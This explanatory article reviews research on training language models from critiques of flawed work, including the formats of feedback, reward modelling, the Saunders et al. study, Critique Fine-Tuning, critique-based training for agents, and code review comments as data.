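# Training evaluative taste from expert critiques of flawed work

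## What expert critiques are and how a model can learn from them

An expert critique is a written account of what is wrong or right in a particular piece of work. Senior programmers write critiques when they comment on a colleague's code, and translators write them when they list the errors in someone else's translation. Since the early 2020s, AI researchers have also used critiques to train language models. They hope the models will learn the judgment behind the critiques, which they might never learn from copying finished work.

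Education researchers call this ability evaluative judgment. *Developing evaluative judgement* (2018), a paper on university teaching, defines it as the capability to "make decisions about the quality of work of oneself and others". For AI systems, it helps to use a slightly more demanding definition, which is the ability to tell better work from worse and to say which features make the difference, including where no test can check the answer. The everyday word for this is "taste". For example, it takes taste to reject code that passes every test but will confuse the next person who has to change it.

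### Measuring judgment

The most common measure is agreement with experts. Researchers take pairs of works that experts have already compared, ask the model which is better, and count how often it matches the experts' choice. Guessing would match half the time. A model can't get a perfect score, because human judges disagree with each other. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), people comparing summaries agreed about 75% of the time, so a model that matched one rater at that rate would be doing roughly as well as another rater.

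Researchers can also test a judge on flaws they already know about. Saunders and colleagues asked people to write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and to record what it was, then counted how often other readers found it. This gives a reliable answer key, but flaws planted to deceive may not resemble accidental ones.

A judge can do well on both measures for bad reasons. *RealCritic* (2025) makes this complaint about an earlier benchmark, CriticBench, which counts a critique as good whenever its final verdict is correct. A model can get full marks for calling a wrong solution wrong, even if its explanation is muddled or irrelevant. Some researchers therefore evaluate the reasons themselves, which requires a rule for what counts as a good one. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025), which tests whether models notice faulty assumptions in a question, accepts a critique only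 if it identifies a specific flaw and clearly explains its nature. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) uses a longer rubric (an explicit list of points to check), which includes whether the critique is specific, can be acted on, prioritizes the most important problems, stays true to the text, covers the main weaknesses and helps the writer revise. None of these points covers whether an expert would have raised the same objection. Checking that requires collecting experts' reasons and comparing them with the model's. *RealCritic* instead judges a critique by whether it leads to a better answer, which measures its usefulness but not its agreement with experts.

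### One flawed function and five kinds of feedback

Suppose a programmer asks for a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and gets this:

```python
def median(values):
    values.sort()
    return values[len(values) // 2]
```

The function returns the correct median for [3, 1, 2], but for [1, 2, 3, 4] it returns 3 instead of 2.5. A subtler fault is that `values.sort()` reorders the caller's list, so another part of the program that relies on the original order may misbehave. A routine test would catch the wrong median. Few people would test for the reordering, but an experienced reviewer would probably object to it.

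A **demonstration** is an example of good work that a model learns to reproduce. Here it would be the request together with something like this:

```python
def median(values):
    ordered = sorted(values)
    mid = len(ordered) // 2
    if len(ordered) % 2:
        return ordered[mid]
    return (ordered[mid - 1] + ordered[mid]) / 2
```

The demonstration doesn't show which choices matter. A model that learns to reproduce the text learns the careful decision to call `sorted`, which makes a fresh copy, along with the arbitrary variable name `ordered`.

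A **correction** is a repaired version of the flawed function. Its text could be identical to a standalone example of a good function, but the learner also has the faulty version and can see where the two differ. A renamed variable also shows up as a difference, so unless the reviewer explains the changes, the learner has to guess which ones were repairs.

A **preference pair** consists of the two functions and a label saying that the second is better. The label doesn't show whether the rater preferred it because of the even-length lists, the reordering, or just a liking for longer code. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which surveys feedback formats, notes that the label also omits how much better the second function is. Saunders and colleagues point out that a person may spend several minutes on a comparison that yields only one bit of information.

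A **score**, such as 4 out of 10, shows how good a reviewer thinks the work is, but not why it lost six points. Reviewers may also score the same work differently, with one giving it a 4 and another a 6.

A **critique** might read: "For lists of even length this returns the upper of the two middle values, when it should average them. It also sorts the caller's list in place; work on a copy." With this, the learner has the reasons, including the one that no test would have caught, but not the repaired code or a ranking of the two complaints. The critique also leaves out that both versions of the function crash on an empty list. The reviewer may have thought a crash was acceptable there, or may have missed it.

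### From feedback to training

A language model is first pretrained on a very large body of text. *Supervised fine-tuning* is further training in which it learns to reproduce given target texts. Training on requests paired with good functions produces a model that writes functions, while training on flawed functions paired with an expert's comments produces a *critic*, a model that writes critiques. Saunders and colleagues trained their critic this way, giving it a passage and a summary as context and using only the human-written critique as the target.

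Preference pairs need different machinery, because a label is not a text to imitate. Their attraction is that people can compare two answers without being able to write a perfect one, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains. The usual method trains a *scalar reward model*, which gives each piece of work a single number. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out the standard formula, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry. If R(A) and R(B) are the numbers for two answers to the same request, the model's probability that a person prefers A is

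$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(R(A) - R(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

A lead of 1 point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 3 points to 95%. Training adjusts R to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The formula uses only differences between scores, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers. The formula also leaves out why people preferred one answer to another. Given the two median functions, training raises the second's score relative to the first's, and it can do this by rewarding any feature that differs between them, including length. Over many varied pairs, the effects of incidental features should tend to cancel out, provided those features don't correlate with the raters' choices.

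*Reinforcement learning* then uses the reward model to train a second model. The second model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the procedure adjusts the second model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. It maximises the average score minus a penalty for drifting away from a frozen copy of that model from before this training. The penalty is needed because a learned score only approximates quality. With enough training, the score can keep rising while true quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

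Critiques can enter training in more than one place. A *generative reward model* writes out its reasons before giving a verdict or score, so its output includes something much like a critique. Researchers can reward it only for reaching the correct verdict (an *outcome reward*) or for stating the reasons that human experts gave (a *rationale reward*). *DeepCritic* (2025) observes that language models' critiques of mathematical solutions tend to be brief and superficial, often just repeating the step they are supposed to examine. To produce better training texts, it has a large model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, criticise each step, criticise its own criticism, and merge the two. The critic is fine-tuned to reproduce these merged critiques, then trained with reinforcement learning on steps labelled right or wrong. No human expert wrote the fine-tuning critiques, so any standards the critic learns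 from them are the larger model's, which may be adequate for checking algebra but are a weaker basis for claims about expert taste.

### The maker, the critic and the scorer

These methods can train the model that makes the work, the critic that comments on it, or the model that scores it. Improving one does not necessarily improve the others. A model trained to write code on thousands of good functions may write a flawless median function and still overlook the in-place sort in someone else's. A scalar reward model may rank functions well but be unable to explain why. A critic may produce fluent, specific criticisms of code that has no flaws.

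Careful evaluations therefore grade a critique separately from the original answer and the revision. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* has graders ignore the original answer's quality when they grade a critique, and uses separate instructions to grade the revised answer only on how well it carried out the advice. Otherwise a mediocre critique of an almost perfect answer could look like a great success.

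One network can play several of these roles, and in the project that did most to establish the subject, it did.

### Saunders and colleagues, 2022

William Saunders, Catherine Yeh, Jeff Wu and their colleagues at OpenAI published their study in 2022, using models in the style of GPT-3. Those models are several generations old, so we can infer little about current ones from the results, but the study is still worth knowing for its questions. Other researchers had already used written human feedback to improve models in computer vision, program synthesis and summarisation. Saunders and colleagues trained the model to write the feedback, and asked how that skill compared with its other skills.

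The task was to summarise one aspect of a short text, such as a story's setting. Labelers wrote over 6,000 questions and summaries on more than 2,000 passages. Then, in successive rounds, they critiqued the model's summaries, judged whether critiques were helpful, and wrote revised summaries. In one example, the model described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game, and the revision placed the kingdom in *Minecraft*. A single model learned all these tasks together by supervised fine-tuning.

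In the main experiment, labelers looked for faults in summaries, either unaided or with eight model-written critiques. They found about 50% more faults with the critiques. The share of the model's summaries they criticised rose from 54% to 78%, and the average rating they gave the model's summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Results on deliberately planted flaws suggest that labelers weren't simply accepting whatever the model wrote. They found these flaws 45% of the time with help and 27% without, and the people who had planted the flaws judged about the same share of critiques valid in both conditions (71% and 73%). Human critiques were still clearly more helpful than the model's.

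Results were less clear when the model used its own critiques to revise its summaries. Revising with a critique beat revising without one only when the model generated several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. Generating several revisions without critiques and keeping the best one seemed to work even better.

The most original part of the study compares producing, detecting and explaining on one scale, the quality of the answers each yields. Producing is scored as the average quality of a single answer. For detecting, the model writes two answers and its own flaw detector, which outputs only yes or no, picks one. For explaining, the model critiques each answer, a person judges whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the answer with the less serious flaw is chosen. If the detector leads to better answers than the critiques do, the model has some information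 about flaws that its critiques leave out.

On summarisation, the detector picked better answers than critiques did, and the gap was about the same for small and large models. The detector also did better on a logic puzzle, but critiques did better on six-digit addition and reading-comprehension questions. The summarisation result is more striking because a human checker can throw out bad guesses in the critiques, while the detector gets no such help.

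The gap between detecting a flaw and articulating it may reflect unspoken taste, like that of an editor who knows a paragraph is bad but can't say why. Saunders and colleagues suggest it may instead reflect a shortcut: the model may recognise a particular labeler's writing style and have learned that this labeler's summaries tend to have faults, in which case it has no reason to articulate. Their data do not settle how much of the gap each explanation accounts for. They also note that critiques may not make sense as a training signal where people's preferences simply differ, which matters for any attempt to teach taste.

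Later work has kept finding that a model's ability to critique depends on whose work it is judging. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) tests how well models find errors in reasoning about sound recordings. Only two critics were better at finding errors in their own reasoning than in other models', and some of the strongest critics overall were markedly worse on their own. A model that makes a bad assumption while solving a problem may well make it again while checking the solution.

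### What people learn from incorrect examples

Teachers used flawed work long before AI researchers did, and psychologists have studied it in controlled experiments, mostly in mathematics. An *erroneous example* is a worked solution containing a mistake that the student has to find, explain or fix. In an influential 2007 study by Große and Renkl, university students explained correct and incorrect solutions to probability problems. *Refuting Misconceptions* (Di Lonardo Burr, Douglas and colleagues, 2020) reports that students who already knew a good deal learned more from the incorrect solutions, while weaker students learned from them only when the errors were highlighted. *Do Novices and Advanced Students benefit from Erroneous Examples differently?* (Chen, Mitrovic and Mathews, 2016) adds that the stronger students' gains appeared on problems quite unlike the ones they had studied, and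 that highlighting the errors did not help these students.

This suggests that learners need some knowledge before they can learn from errors, but the evidence is mixed. Heemsoth and Heinze (2014) found a similar result with sixth-graders learning fractions. Only the stronger pupils gained fraction knowledge from erroneous examples, and weaker ones did better with correct solutions. But weak and strong pupils benefited alike in a 2014 study of decimals by Adams and colleagues and in a larger replication by McLaren and colleagues, both described by Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues. Barbieri and Silla (2023), in *Evoking learning by examples through reducing misconceptions and highlighting procedures*, cite an algebra study in which the weakest students benefited most, possibly because the examples drew their attention to mistakes they were likely to make.

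Differences in how much help the materials gave may explain much of the conflict. In the decimal studies, a computer tutor walked pupils through finding, explaining and correcting each error, so even weak pupils were unlikely to absorb a wrong solution. A 2025 review of 40 studies by Dieterich, Rumann and Rodemer gives this explanation some support. According to *Wrong answers, right learning*, a university teaching note from UMPI, the review found that the benefit of studying errors depends on prior knowledge, prompts and feedback, and the complexity of the task.

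*A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) pooled 177 results from 42 papers and found that erroneous examples had a small average advantage, 0.136 standard deviations, over correct examples or ordinary problem-solving. The advantage was larger when students received an explanation of the error or had to write one. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto, Clerjuste and colleagues, 2023) found an average gain of 0.48 standard deviations from worked examples of all kinds, with larger effects in studies that used only correct examples than in those that included incorrect ones. It also found that prompting students to explain the examples reduced the benefit. The two findings about explanation can both be true if students mostly understand correct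 solutions without explanation but need one to understand incorrect solutions.

These averages mostly concern solving problems, though, and several of the individual studies suggest that errors may be more useful for teaching students to recognize and fix mistakes. In the decimal study, pupils who worked with errors were also more accurate at judging whether their own answers were right. Heemsoth and Heinze's pupils understood incorrect strategies better, regardless of how their skill with fractions changed. Chen and colleagues taught students to write database queries and separately tested whether they could repair faulty ones. Novices who had seen erroneous examples improved from 39% to 88% on the repair questions, while those who had seen only correct examples went from 42% to 57%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Each of those groups had only six students, and more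 than half of the original volunteers never finished the final test, so this result is only suggestive.

A critique is more like an error that has been highlighted and explained than one shown without comment, and human learners benefit more from the explained kind. It is hard to tell from classroom evidence how far this applies to language models, which have already had extensive pretraining and learn by a different process. *Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) tests this directly by comparing models trained on critiques with models trained on good solutions.

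## Learning to write critiques compared with copying good work

The simplest way to train on critiques is the one that Saunders and colleagues used, supervised fine-tuning with the critique as the target. If $x$ is a problem, $y$ an answer that may be flawed, and $c$ a critique of that answer, training maximises

$$\log P(c \mid x, y) = \sum_{j} \log P(c_j \mid x, y, c_{<j}),$$

where $c_j$ is the critique's $j$-th token (a word or part of a word) and $c_{<j}$ is the text before it. Training on demonstrations maximises $\log P(y^* \mid x)$ instead, where $y^*$ is a good answer. For the median function, a demonstration makes the model more likely to write `sorted(values)` when someone asks for a median. A critique makes it more likely to write "it also sorts the caller's list in place" when someone shows it the faulty code. The faulty code is only context, so the model doesn't learn to write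 it.

Researchers then usually test the model on a task it didn't practise, by giving it new problems to solve instead of answers to criticise. If it solves more than before, learning to explain faults must have changed something that the model also uses to solve problems. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (Light, Cui and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to dialogue systems of 2016, which got better at answering questions by learning to predict what a teacher would say about their answers.

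### Why a critique might teach more, or less

The main argument for critiques is that the critic names the requirement the work violates, while a demonstration leaves the model to guess which of its features matter. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training models with reinforcement learning, makes the stronger claim that imitation can teach anything an expert can demonstrate but "cannot reach anything you can only judge". It argues that the model copies the expert's steps without learning why they were good or what to do in a situation unlike the examples, and that at best it becomes as good as the expert.

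A model that sees thousands of varied demonstrations can infer a good deal about the standard behind them, because the standard is what they have in common. Training on critiques with the formula above is also imitation. The model learns to reproduce an expert's comments, and it could pick up the expert's tone and favourite complaints without the judgment. It is more defensible to claim only that each critique carries more information about the standard than a demonstration does, so the model should need fewer critiques.

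However, a critique covers only the faults of the work at hand, and work can be free of faults without being excellent. Acting on every comment will produce a good median function, but it may still leave a novel dull, which is one reason to train on authors' complete works as well. Experiments with critiques are also hard to interpret, because critics often write out the right answer along with the complaint, so a model that learns from such critiques is getting demonstrations too.

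In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) worked out exactly how much different kinds of feedback help in an artificial problem. A learner has to find a hidden solution of $L$ steps, each chosen from $|S|$ possibilities. It proposes a complete solution, receives feedback and tries again. The last column of the table shows how the difficulty grows, using 5 steps with 10 possibilities each.

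| Feedback on each attempt | Difficulty grows like | 5 steps, 10 possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | $\lvert S\rvert^L$ | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | $\lvert S\rvert L$ | 50 |
| A correction of the first wrong step | $L$ | 5 |
| The complete right solution | constant | 1 |

A learner given only a verdict may have to try every combination. If it knows where the first mistake is, it can settle the steps one at a time, and a correction settles a step at once. Xu and colleagues measure difficulty by the *transfer eluder dimension*, the length of the longest possible run of new attempts. An attempt counts as new if two hypotheses about the problem both fit the feedback on all earlier attempts but still disagree noticeably about how good this attempt is. They give an algorithm whose total loss of reward over $T$ attempts grows no faster than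 roughly $T^{3/4}$ times the square root of this dimension.

So in this problem critiques are vastly better than scores, and demonstrations are better than critiques. But that ranking depends on there being one right answer and every other answer being worth nothing, so that seeing the right answer reveals the value of all the others. Xu and colleagues also describe a case where the feedback reveals the best answer and the remaining answers can have any value at all. The learner can act perfectly after one attempt, yet the dimension is infinite because the learner still doesn't know how good any other answer is. This is a formal example of a learner that can produce perfect work without being able to judge other people's, though Xu and colleagues regard the infinite dimension as a shortcoming of their measure.

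The theory assumes a learner that interprets feedback correctly, and it concerns repeated attempts at one problem with no change to a model's parameters, so it can't predict what fine-tuning will do. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) can't predict this either. It treats each piece of feedback as evidence about a hidden requirement. Its method guesses which requirement a complaint refers to, then tests the guess before relying on it. On a film-recommendation task, the method succeeded 73% of the time within 20 attempts, compared with 42% for the best ordinary prompting method. Identifying the requirement behind a complaint does seem to help a lot, at least when the requirements are fixed and few.

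### Critique Fine-Tuning

*Critique Fine-Tuning* made the case for critiques with an experiment on 50,000 questions from WebInstruct, a collection that draws on educational and quiz websites. About 65% of the collection is mathematics. GPT-4o critiqued the existing answer to each question and ended each critique by judging the answer right or wrong. For example, one answer correctly explained how cell division by mitosis lets organisms grow and repair themselves, but added that it produces eggs and sperm. GPT-4o's critique accepted the first part and pointed out that eggs and sperm come from a different process, meiosis.

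The researchers compared training on these critiques with training on three sets of demonstrations, each also containing 50,000 examples. The first was the original answers, errors included. The second was original answers that GPT-4o had judged correct. The third was GPT-4o's own answers to the same questions. They trained three models of about 7 billion parameters and averaged their accuracy on six mathematics tests.

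| Model | Untrained | Original answers | Verified answers | GPT-4o's answers | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3 | 16.1 | 21.8 | 24.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4 | 20.2 | 38.2 | 36.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 35.1 | 40.4 | 50.4 | 57.1 |

The comparison with GPT-4o's answers matters most because GPT-4o also wrote the critiques. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored an average of 6.7 points higher when trained on the critiques than when trained on the answers. The lead was 16.6 points on Minerva-Math, a set of university-level problems, but only 0.9 on GSM8K, which uses school problems. Without Minerva-Math, the average lead would be 4.7 points. Two of the other tests are tiny, and the lead on each amounts to two questions.

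Longer critiques give the model more text to learn from, so the researchers also trained on critiques about as long as ordinary answers. The model scored 55.2, which suggests that length explains little of the advantage. Critiques from a weaker teacher, GPT-4o-mini, gave 52.0. The paper compares this with the 40.4 from verified answers, but GPT-4o's own answers are a stronger baseline at 50.4. A 1.6-point lead over them is still a decent result for a weaker teacher. However, the paper has no run on GPT-4o-mini's own answers, so its results don't separate the effect of the teacher from the effect of the format.

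The advantage of training on critiques depends heavily on the quality of the demonstrations they are compared with. On WebInstruct, training on critiques scored 22 points higher than training on the original answers. The gap was 15.8 points on MetaMathQA, a cleaner dataset, and 5.9 on NuminaMath. So some of the larger gaps reflect bad demonstrations as much as good critiques. Adding 50,000 high-quality solutions from a fourth dataset, AceMath, to the critiques lowered the score from 57.1 to 54.8, and training on the critiques first and then the solutions lowered it to 51.6. The paper concludes that the two kinds of training may conflict.

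Several features of the design make it hard to say what the model learned. GPT-4o judged about 56% of the answers correct, so most of the critiques approved the answer. A critique that agrees with each step of a correct solution is not very different from a demonstration with commentary. The paper also puts the error rate of these answers above 50%. If that is right, GPT-4o approved some wrong ones. The researchers read 50 of the critiques and found mistakes in about 20% of them, such as missed errors or objections to correct steps. In one, GPT-4o used invalid algebra to approve a faulty solution to a quadratic equation.

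The researchers also picked the best version of each model by its score on MATH-500, a sample of problems from MATH, one of the six tests they report. Since they did this for every method, it probably inflates all the MATH scores and affects the comparison between methods less. No human expert wrote the critiques. The study compares two ways of learning from a stronger model, in a subject with checkable answers, and the scores measure how well the student models solve problems.

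### One problem, and stronger students

A follow-up from the same group suggests that much of the improvement came from ability the models already had. Wang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning*, trained models on critiques of answers to a single problem about wind pressure on a sail. Ten models wrote 100 solutions, seven stronger models criticised them, and the researchers kept 600 critiques. This training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score across six mathematics tests from 27.3 to 42.2. Training on 600 correct solutions to the same problem lowered the score to 22.9, and training on solutions to about 40,000 different problems raised it only to 28.9.

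A model can learn to check its steps, or to write in a style that suits the tests, from one problem about a sail, but it can't learn much mathematics. Reinforcement learning on one problem did nearly as well as training on critiques (40.2), and Wang, Nie and colleagues cite earlier findings that even random rewards improve Qwen2.5-Math models. Those findings did not extend to the Llama family, while training on critiques did raise a small Llama model's score from 17.5 to 21.7. The benefit of critiques is therefore probably not just a quirk of Qwen, though it is much smaller for the Llama model.

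One of the training examples printed in the paper contains a mistaken critique. The solution rounds the cube root of 2,048, about 12.7, down to a wind speed of 12. The critique reports that substituting 12 into the formula gives the required pressure of 32 pounds, and it declares the answer "completely correct". The formula actually gives 27 pounds. A single example doesn't show how common such errors were, and the researchers filtered out critiques they found to be wrong. Still, it seems that training of this kind can improve problem-solving even when some of the critiques are wrong.

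The critic was also prompted to give the correct solution whenever the answer was wrong, so many of the targets probably contained demonstrations. Using solutions from ten models gave better results (42.2) than using solutions from only one (38.7 or less). A problem that the student solved about half the time also worked better than a very easy or very hard one. Both findings are consistent with students learning most from a range of plausible mistakes, but they are equally consistent with students learning most from a range of plausible corrections.

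Wang, Nie and colleagues report mixed results on models that already reason well, and others have found worse results. In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) took a 7-billion-parameter model that already wrote long chains of reasoning before answering and trained it on the original data from *Critique Fine-Tuning*. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, fell from 55.6% to 44.8%. They attribute the drop to the brevity of GPT-4o's critiques, which contained no long reasoning.

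Their own method replaces GPT-4o with the student. The model answers a problem, criticises its answer at length, and trains only on critiques whose result matches an answer key. For comparison, they also trained it on the same number of its own correct solutions. Averaged over four tests, the model scored 61.7 when trained on critiques and 59.1 when trained on solutions. In three other models, the lead was between 0.8 and 1.2 points. With a stronger teacher, DeepSeek-R1, training on critiques scored 60.2 on AIME 2024 and training on solutions scored 59.2. Training on critiques scored higher in each of these comparisons, but by far less than in 2025. Light and colleagues point out that the critiques in this method can include complete corrected solutions, which makes even the small lead hard to interpret.

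### Critiques and corrections for agents

*Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating the critique from the correction. Its experiments use agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps using tools, in two simulated environments. In the airline and retail parts of τ²-Bench, an agent helps a customer with tasks such as changing a flight, while following the company's written policy. In WebShop, an agent searches an online shop for a product that meets a request and buys it.

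Four student models attempted each training task 16 times. An expert model, Gemma 4 31B, reviewed the attempts step by step. For each wrong step it wrote one sentence about the mistake, followed by the action that the agent should have taken. The researchers then trained the students on these reviews in four ways:

- Action distillation deletes the wrong step from the record and trains the student to produce the corrected action in its place.
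- Correction only keeps the wrong step, adds a message that it was a mistake, and trains the student to produce the corrected action.
- Critique only also keeps the wrong step, but trains the student to explain the mistake.
- The full method, which they call CAFT (Critique-Augmented Agentic Fine-Tuning), trains the student to explain the mistake and then produce the corrected action.

In every version, the student also learned to repeat its own correct steps, at a tenth of the weight. The students received no critiques during the final test, which measured the percentage of tasks they completed.

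| Environment and student | Untrained | Correction only | Critique only | Lead of critique over correction | Action distillation | Full CAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5 | 37.0 | 42.6 | 5.6 | 35.9 | 46.6 |
| τ²-Bench, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4 | 49.3 | 53.2 | 3.9 | 49.7 | 52.1 |
| τ²-Bench, Gemma 4 31B | 65.1 | 67.0 | 69.4 | 2.4 | 66.7 | 69.4 |
| τ²-Bench, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8 | 57.6 | 59.3 | 1.7 | 52.1 | 60.3 |
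| WebShop, Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1 | 55.9 | 60.3 | 4.4 | 54.6 | 65.3 |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1 | 58.0 | 59.5 | 1.5 | 59.2 | 62.6 |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 31B | 53.1 | 57.9 | 60.4 | 2.5 | 59.6 | 61.0 |
| WebShop, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 24.3 | 37.1 | 54.8 | 17.7 | 31.6 | 58.9 |

Training on critiques alone beat training on corrections alone in all eight settings, by 5.0 points on average. Much of that average comes from Nemotron on WebShop, where the lead was 17.7 points; the other seven settings average 3.1. The smallest leads, 1.5 and 1.7 points on tests of 100 and 60 tasks, could easily be noise, but eight results in the same direction are harder to dismiss. The full method also beat action distillation in all eight settings, by 8.4 points on average. Adding critiques to corrections raised scores by about 7 points, while adding corrections to critiques raised them by about 2.

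This is stronger evidence for critiques than anything in the mathematics experiments, because the student sees the same mistakes from the same expert and only the training target changes. But critiques and corrections aren't fully separated, because a critique can reveal the correct action. For example, one sample critique in the expert's instructions is "I clicked Buy Now before selecting the requested color", and anyone who reads it knows to select the colour next. This critique also states a rule that applies to the next purchase, while the matching correction is only a click on one particular colour. That may be why the critique teaches more, but Zeng and colleagues did not test this explanation and say that a theory of why critiques help is still missing.

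The expert also had a large advantage over its students. In τ²-Bench, it saw the correct sequence of actions, the customer's hidden instructions and the criteria for success. When the researchers withheld this information, the three smaller students' success rates fell by an average of 7.5 points. For the two smaller Gemma models, full CAFT with an uninformed expert did worse than action distillation with an informed one (34.2 against 35.9, and 44.7 against 49.7). Detailed instructions about what counts as a mistake mattered much less. The expert's access to answers probably also explains how the smallest Gemma student scored 65.3 on WebShop when the expert, working alone, scored 53.1. Design and fiction have no such answer key, so the critic would need to know what good work requires. A human expert may know that, but these experiments don't include one.

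Copying the expert's complete attempts, the most common way to train agents, gave less clear results. On τ²-Bench it beat CAFT for two of the three smaller students, with 50.4 against 46.6 for Gemma 4 E2B and 53.8 against 52.1 for Gemma 4 E4B. Nemotron did better with CAFT, at 60.3 against 53.3. On WebShop, copying reduced success to between 15% and 19%, well below the untrained students, because the agents kept searching until they ran out of turns and never bought anything. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the students had copied the way the expert explores but not its rule for stopping. If so, the demonstrations may have left that rule out, just as a record of someone buying a jacket doesn't show why they thought it was good enough. But the training itself may also have been at fault, since every student got so much worse, and one failure is weak evidence about demonstrations in general.

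A half-and-half mixture of expert attempts and CAFT data was best for both Gemma students on τ²-Bench, at 53.7 and 60.1, but worse than CAFT alone for Nemotron. The Gemma results contradict the finding in *Critique Fine-Tuning* that demonstrations only dilute critiques. This may be because these demonstrations covered whole tasks, including the ordinary steps that no critic comments on. Zeng and colleagues found that such steps matter, since Nemotron's success fell by 7.1 points when they removed the student's own correct steps from CAFT's training data. They also used a higher learning rate for the expert attempts and the mixture than for CAFT alone, so training settings may account for some of the differences.

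The researchers tested whether the benefit survives further training, using one student model on τ²-Bench. After reinforcement learning, the model that had first been trained with CAFT scored about 5 points higher on new tasks than the one that had no earlier training or the one that had first learned to copy the expert. The copying model earned higher rewards than the untrained one on the training tasks but did no better on new ones. A second round of CAFT improved all four students on WebShop, by 5.3 points on average, but on τ²-Bench it improved only two and made the other two worse.

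One of the four students was Gemma 4 31B itself, which improved from its own critiques when it could see the answers. Light and colleagues removed this outside help. Their small coding agent, Qwen3.5-4B, attempted to fix real software bugs, wrote a paragraph about each attempt, and trained only on those paragraphs. After 20 rounds of training, it solved 49.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard bug-fixing test, up from 44.2%. GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning that rewards successful attempts, reached 48.0% in 40 rounds. Telling the agent whether its fix had passed the final tests made no difference, apparently because it had already learned enough from running its own tests.

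Several details suggest that the content of the explanations mattered. Training made the agent more likely to repeat 32% of its correct steps and 21% of its incorrect ones, while reinforcement learning made it more likely to repeat both at about equal rates. When the researchers asked the agent to explain how it could have solved a problem more directly, its later attempts used about 12% less text. Giving extra weight to sentences about corrections or evidence raised success on a set of training problems from 50.6% to about 54%. The gain can't have come from a stronger model's knowledge, since no stronger model wrote the explanations. But the agent had real feedback from running code, and nobody checked whether its explanations were true.

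### Whether the trained models can criticise

All of these scores measure how well the trained models do the work. The only evidence in *Critique Fine-Tuning* of how well they judge it is in an appendix, where the researchers asked their best model to criticise its own answers and try again if it found a mistake. In one version it did everything in a single response, and in the other it wrote the critique separately and could make up to eight attempts.

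Neither version of self-critique helped. The best self-critique result on MATH was 77.9%, while the model scored 80.2% when it answered directly. Part of that gap comes from a setting that makes the model's output more random, which the self-critique runs needed to avoid repetition. With the same setting, answering directly still scored higher in ten of twelve comparisons, and at most half a point lower in the other two. The model both approved wrong answers and rejected right ones. Asked how many pairs of one bowl and one glass can be made from four bowls and four glasses, it once answered 1 and approved that answer. Another time it correctly answered 16 but rejected it.

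This failure is striking after training on 50,000 critiques, even though a model's own mistakes are especially hard for it to catch. Wang, Song and colleagues had their models critique answers from a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which had solved 23.3% of the AIME 2024 problems. Each critic had one chance to criticise and correct those answers. The critic they started from repaired one answer and spoiled two, lowering accuracy to 20.0%. After training on its own critiques, it repaired four and spoiled one, raising accuracy to 33.3%. Training on critiques by DeepSeek-R1 brought accuracy to 40.0%.

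So training on critiques can improve a critic, though with 30 problems these differences amount to only a few answers. The scores are also oddly low compared with how the models did on the same problems alone. The starting model solved 55.6% and the version trained on its own critiques solved 60.2%, but both did much worse when given a flawed solution. Evidently, knowing how to solve a problem isn't enough to see what is wrong with a bad solution, or at least to avoid being misled by it.

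Neither study gave the same test to a model trained on demonstrations. Wang, Song and colleagues had such models but compared them only as problem-solvers. Their critics may have improved because they learned from critiques, or because any further training on hard mathematics would have helped. Giving the demonstration-trained models the same test would show whether critiques teach better judgment than good examples do, and it would have taken very little extra work.

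Studies that train a separate critic to help another model have had mixed results. In *RefCritic* (2025), critics fine-tuned on about 10,000 critiques of mathematical solutions became much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Yet when another model revised its answers using their comments, it improved only slightly, and sometimes less than it did by criticising itself. In *Critique-RL* (2025), comments from critics trained in the same way raised accuracy on MATH by 7.3 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 6.1 points for a 7-billion-parameter one, but could lower it on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) found that comments from weaker models improved stronger models' answers in reasoning and instruction-following, although poor comments helped less.

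## Code review as training data

Most of the critiques in those experiments came from other models, but software projects have been accumulating critiques from people for years. On GitHub, which hosts many open-source projects, a programmer proposes a change by opening a pull request, which shows the lines to be removed and added. Other programmers comment on particular lines, the author revises the code, and someone eventually merges the change into the project or drops it. Public projects have accumulated millions of these comments, each attached to the code it discusses.

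Code review comments seem well suited to teaching taste because reviewers object to confusing names and needless complexity as well as bugs, in code they may have to maintain. However, reviewers write for a colleague who knows the project, and not all of them are experts. *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (Lin, 2024) proposes training methods that use each reviewer's past experience of writing and reviewing code as a sign of how good their comments are likely to be.

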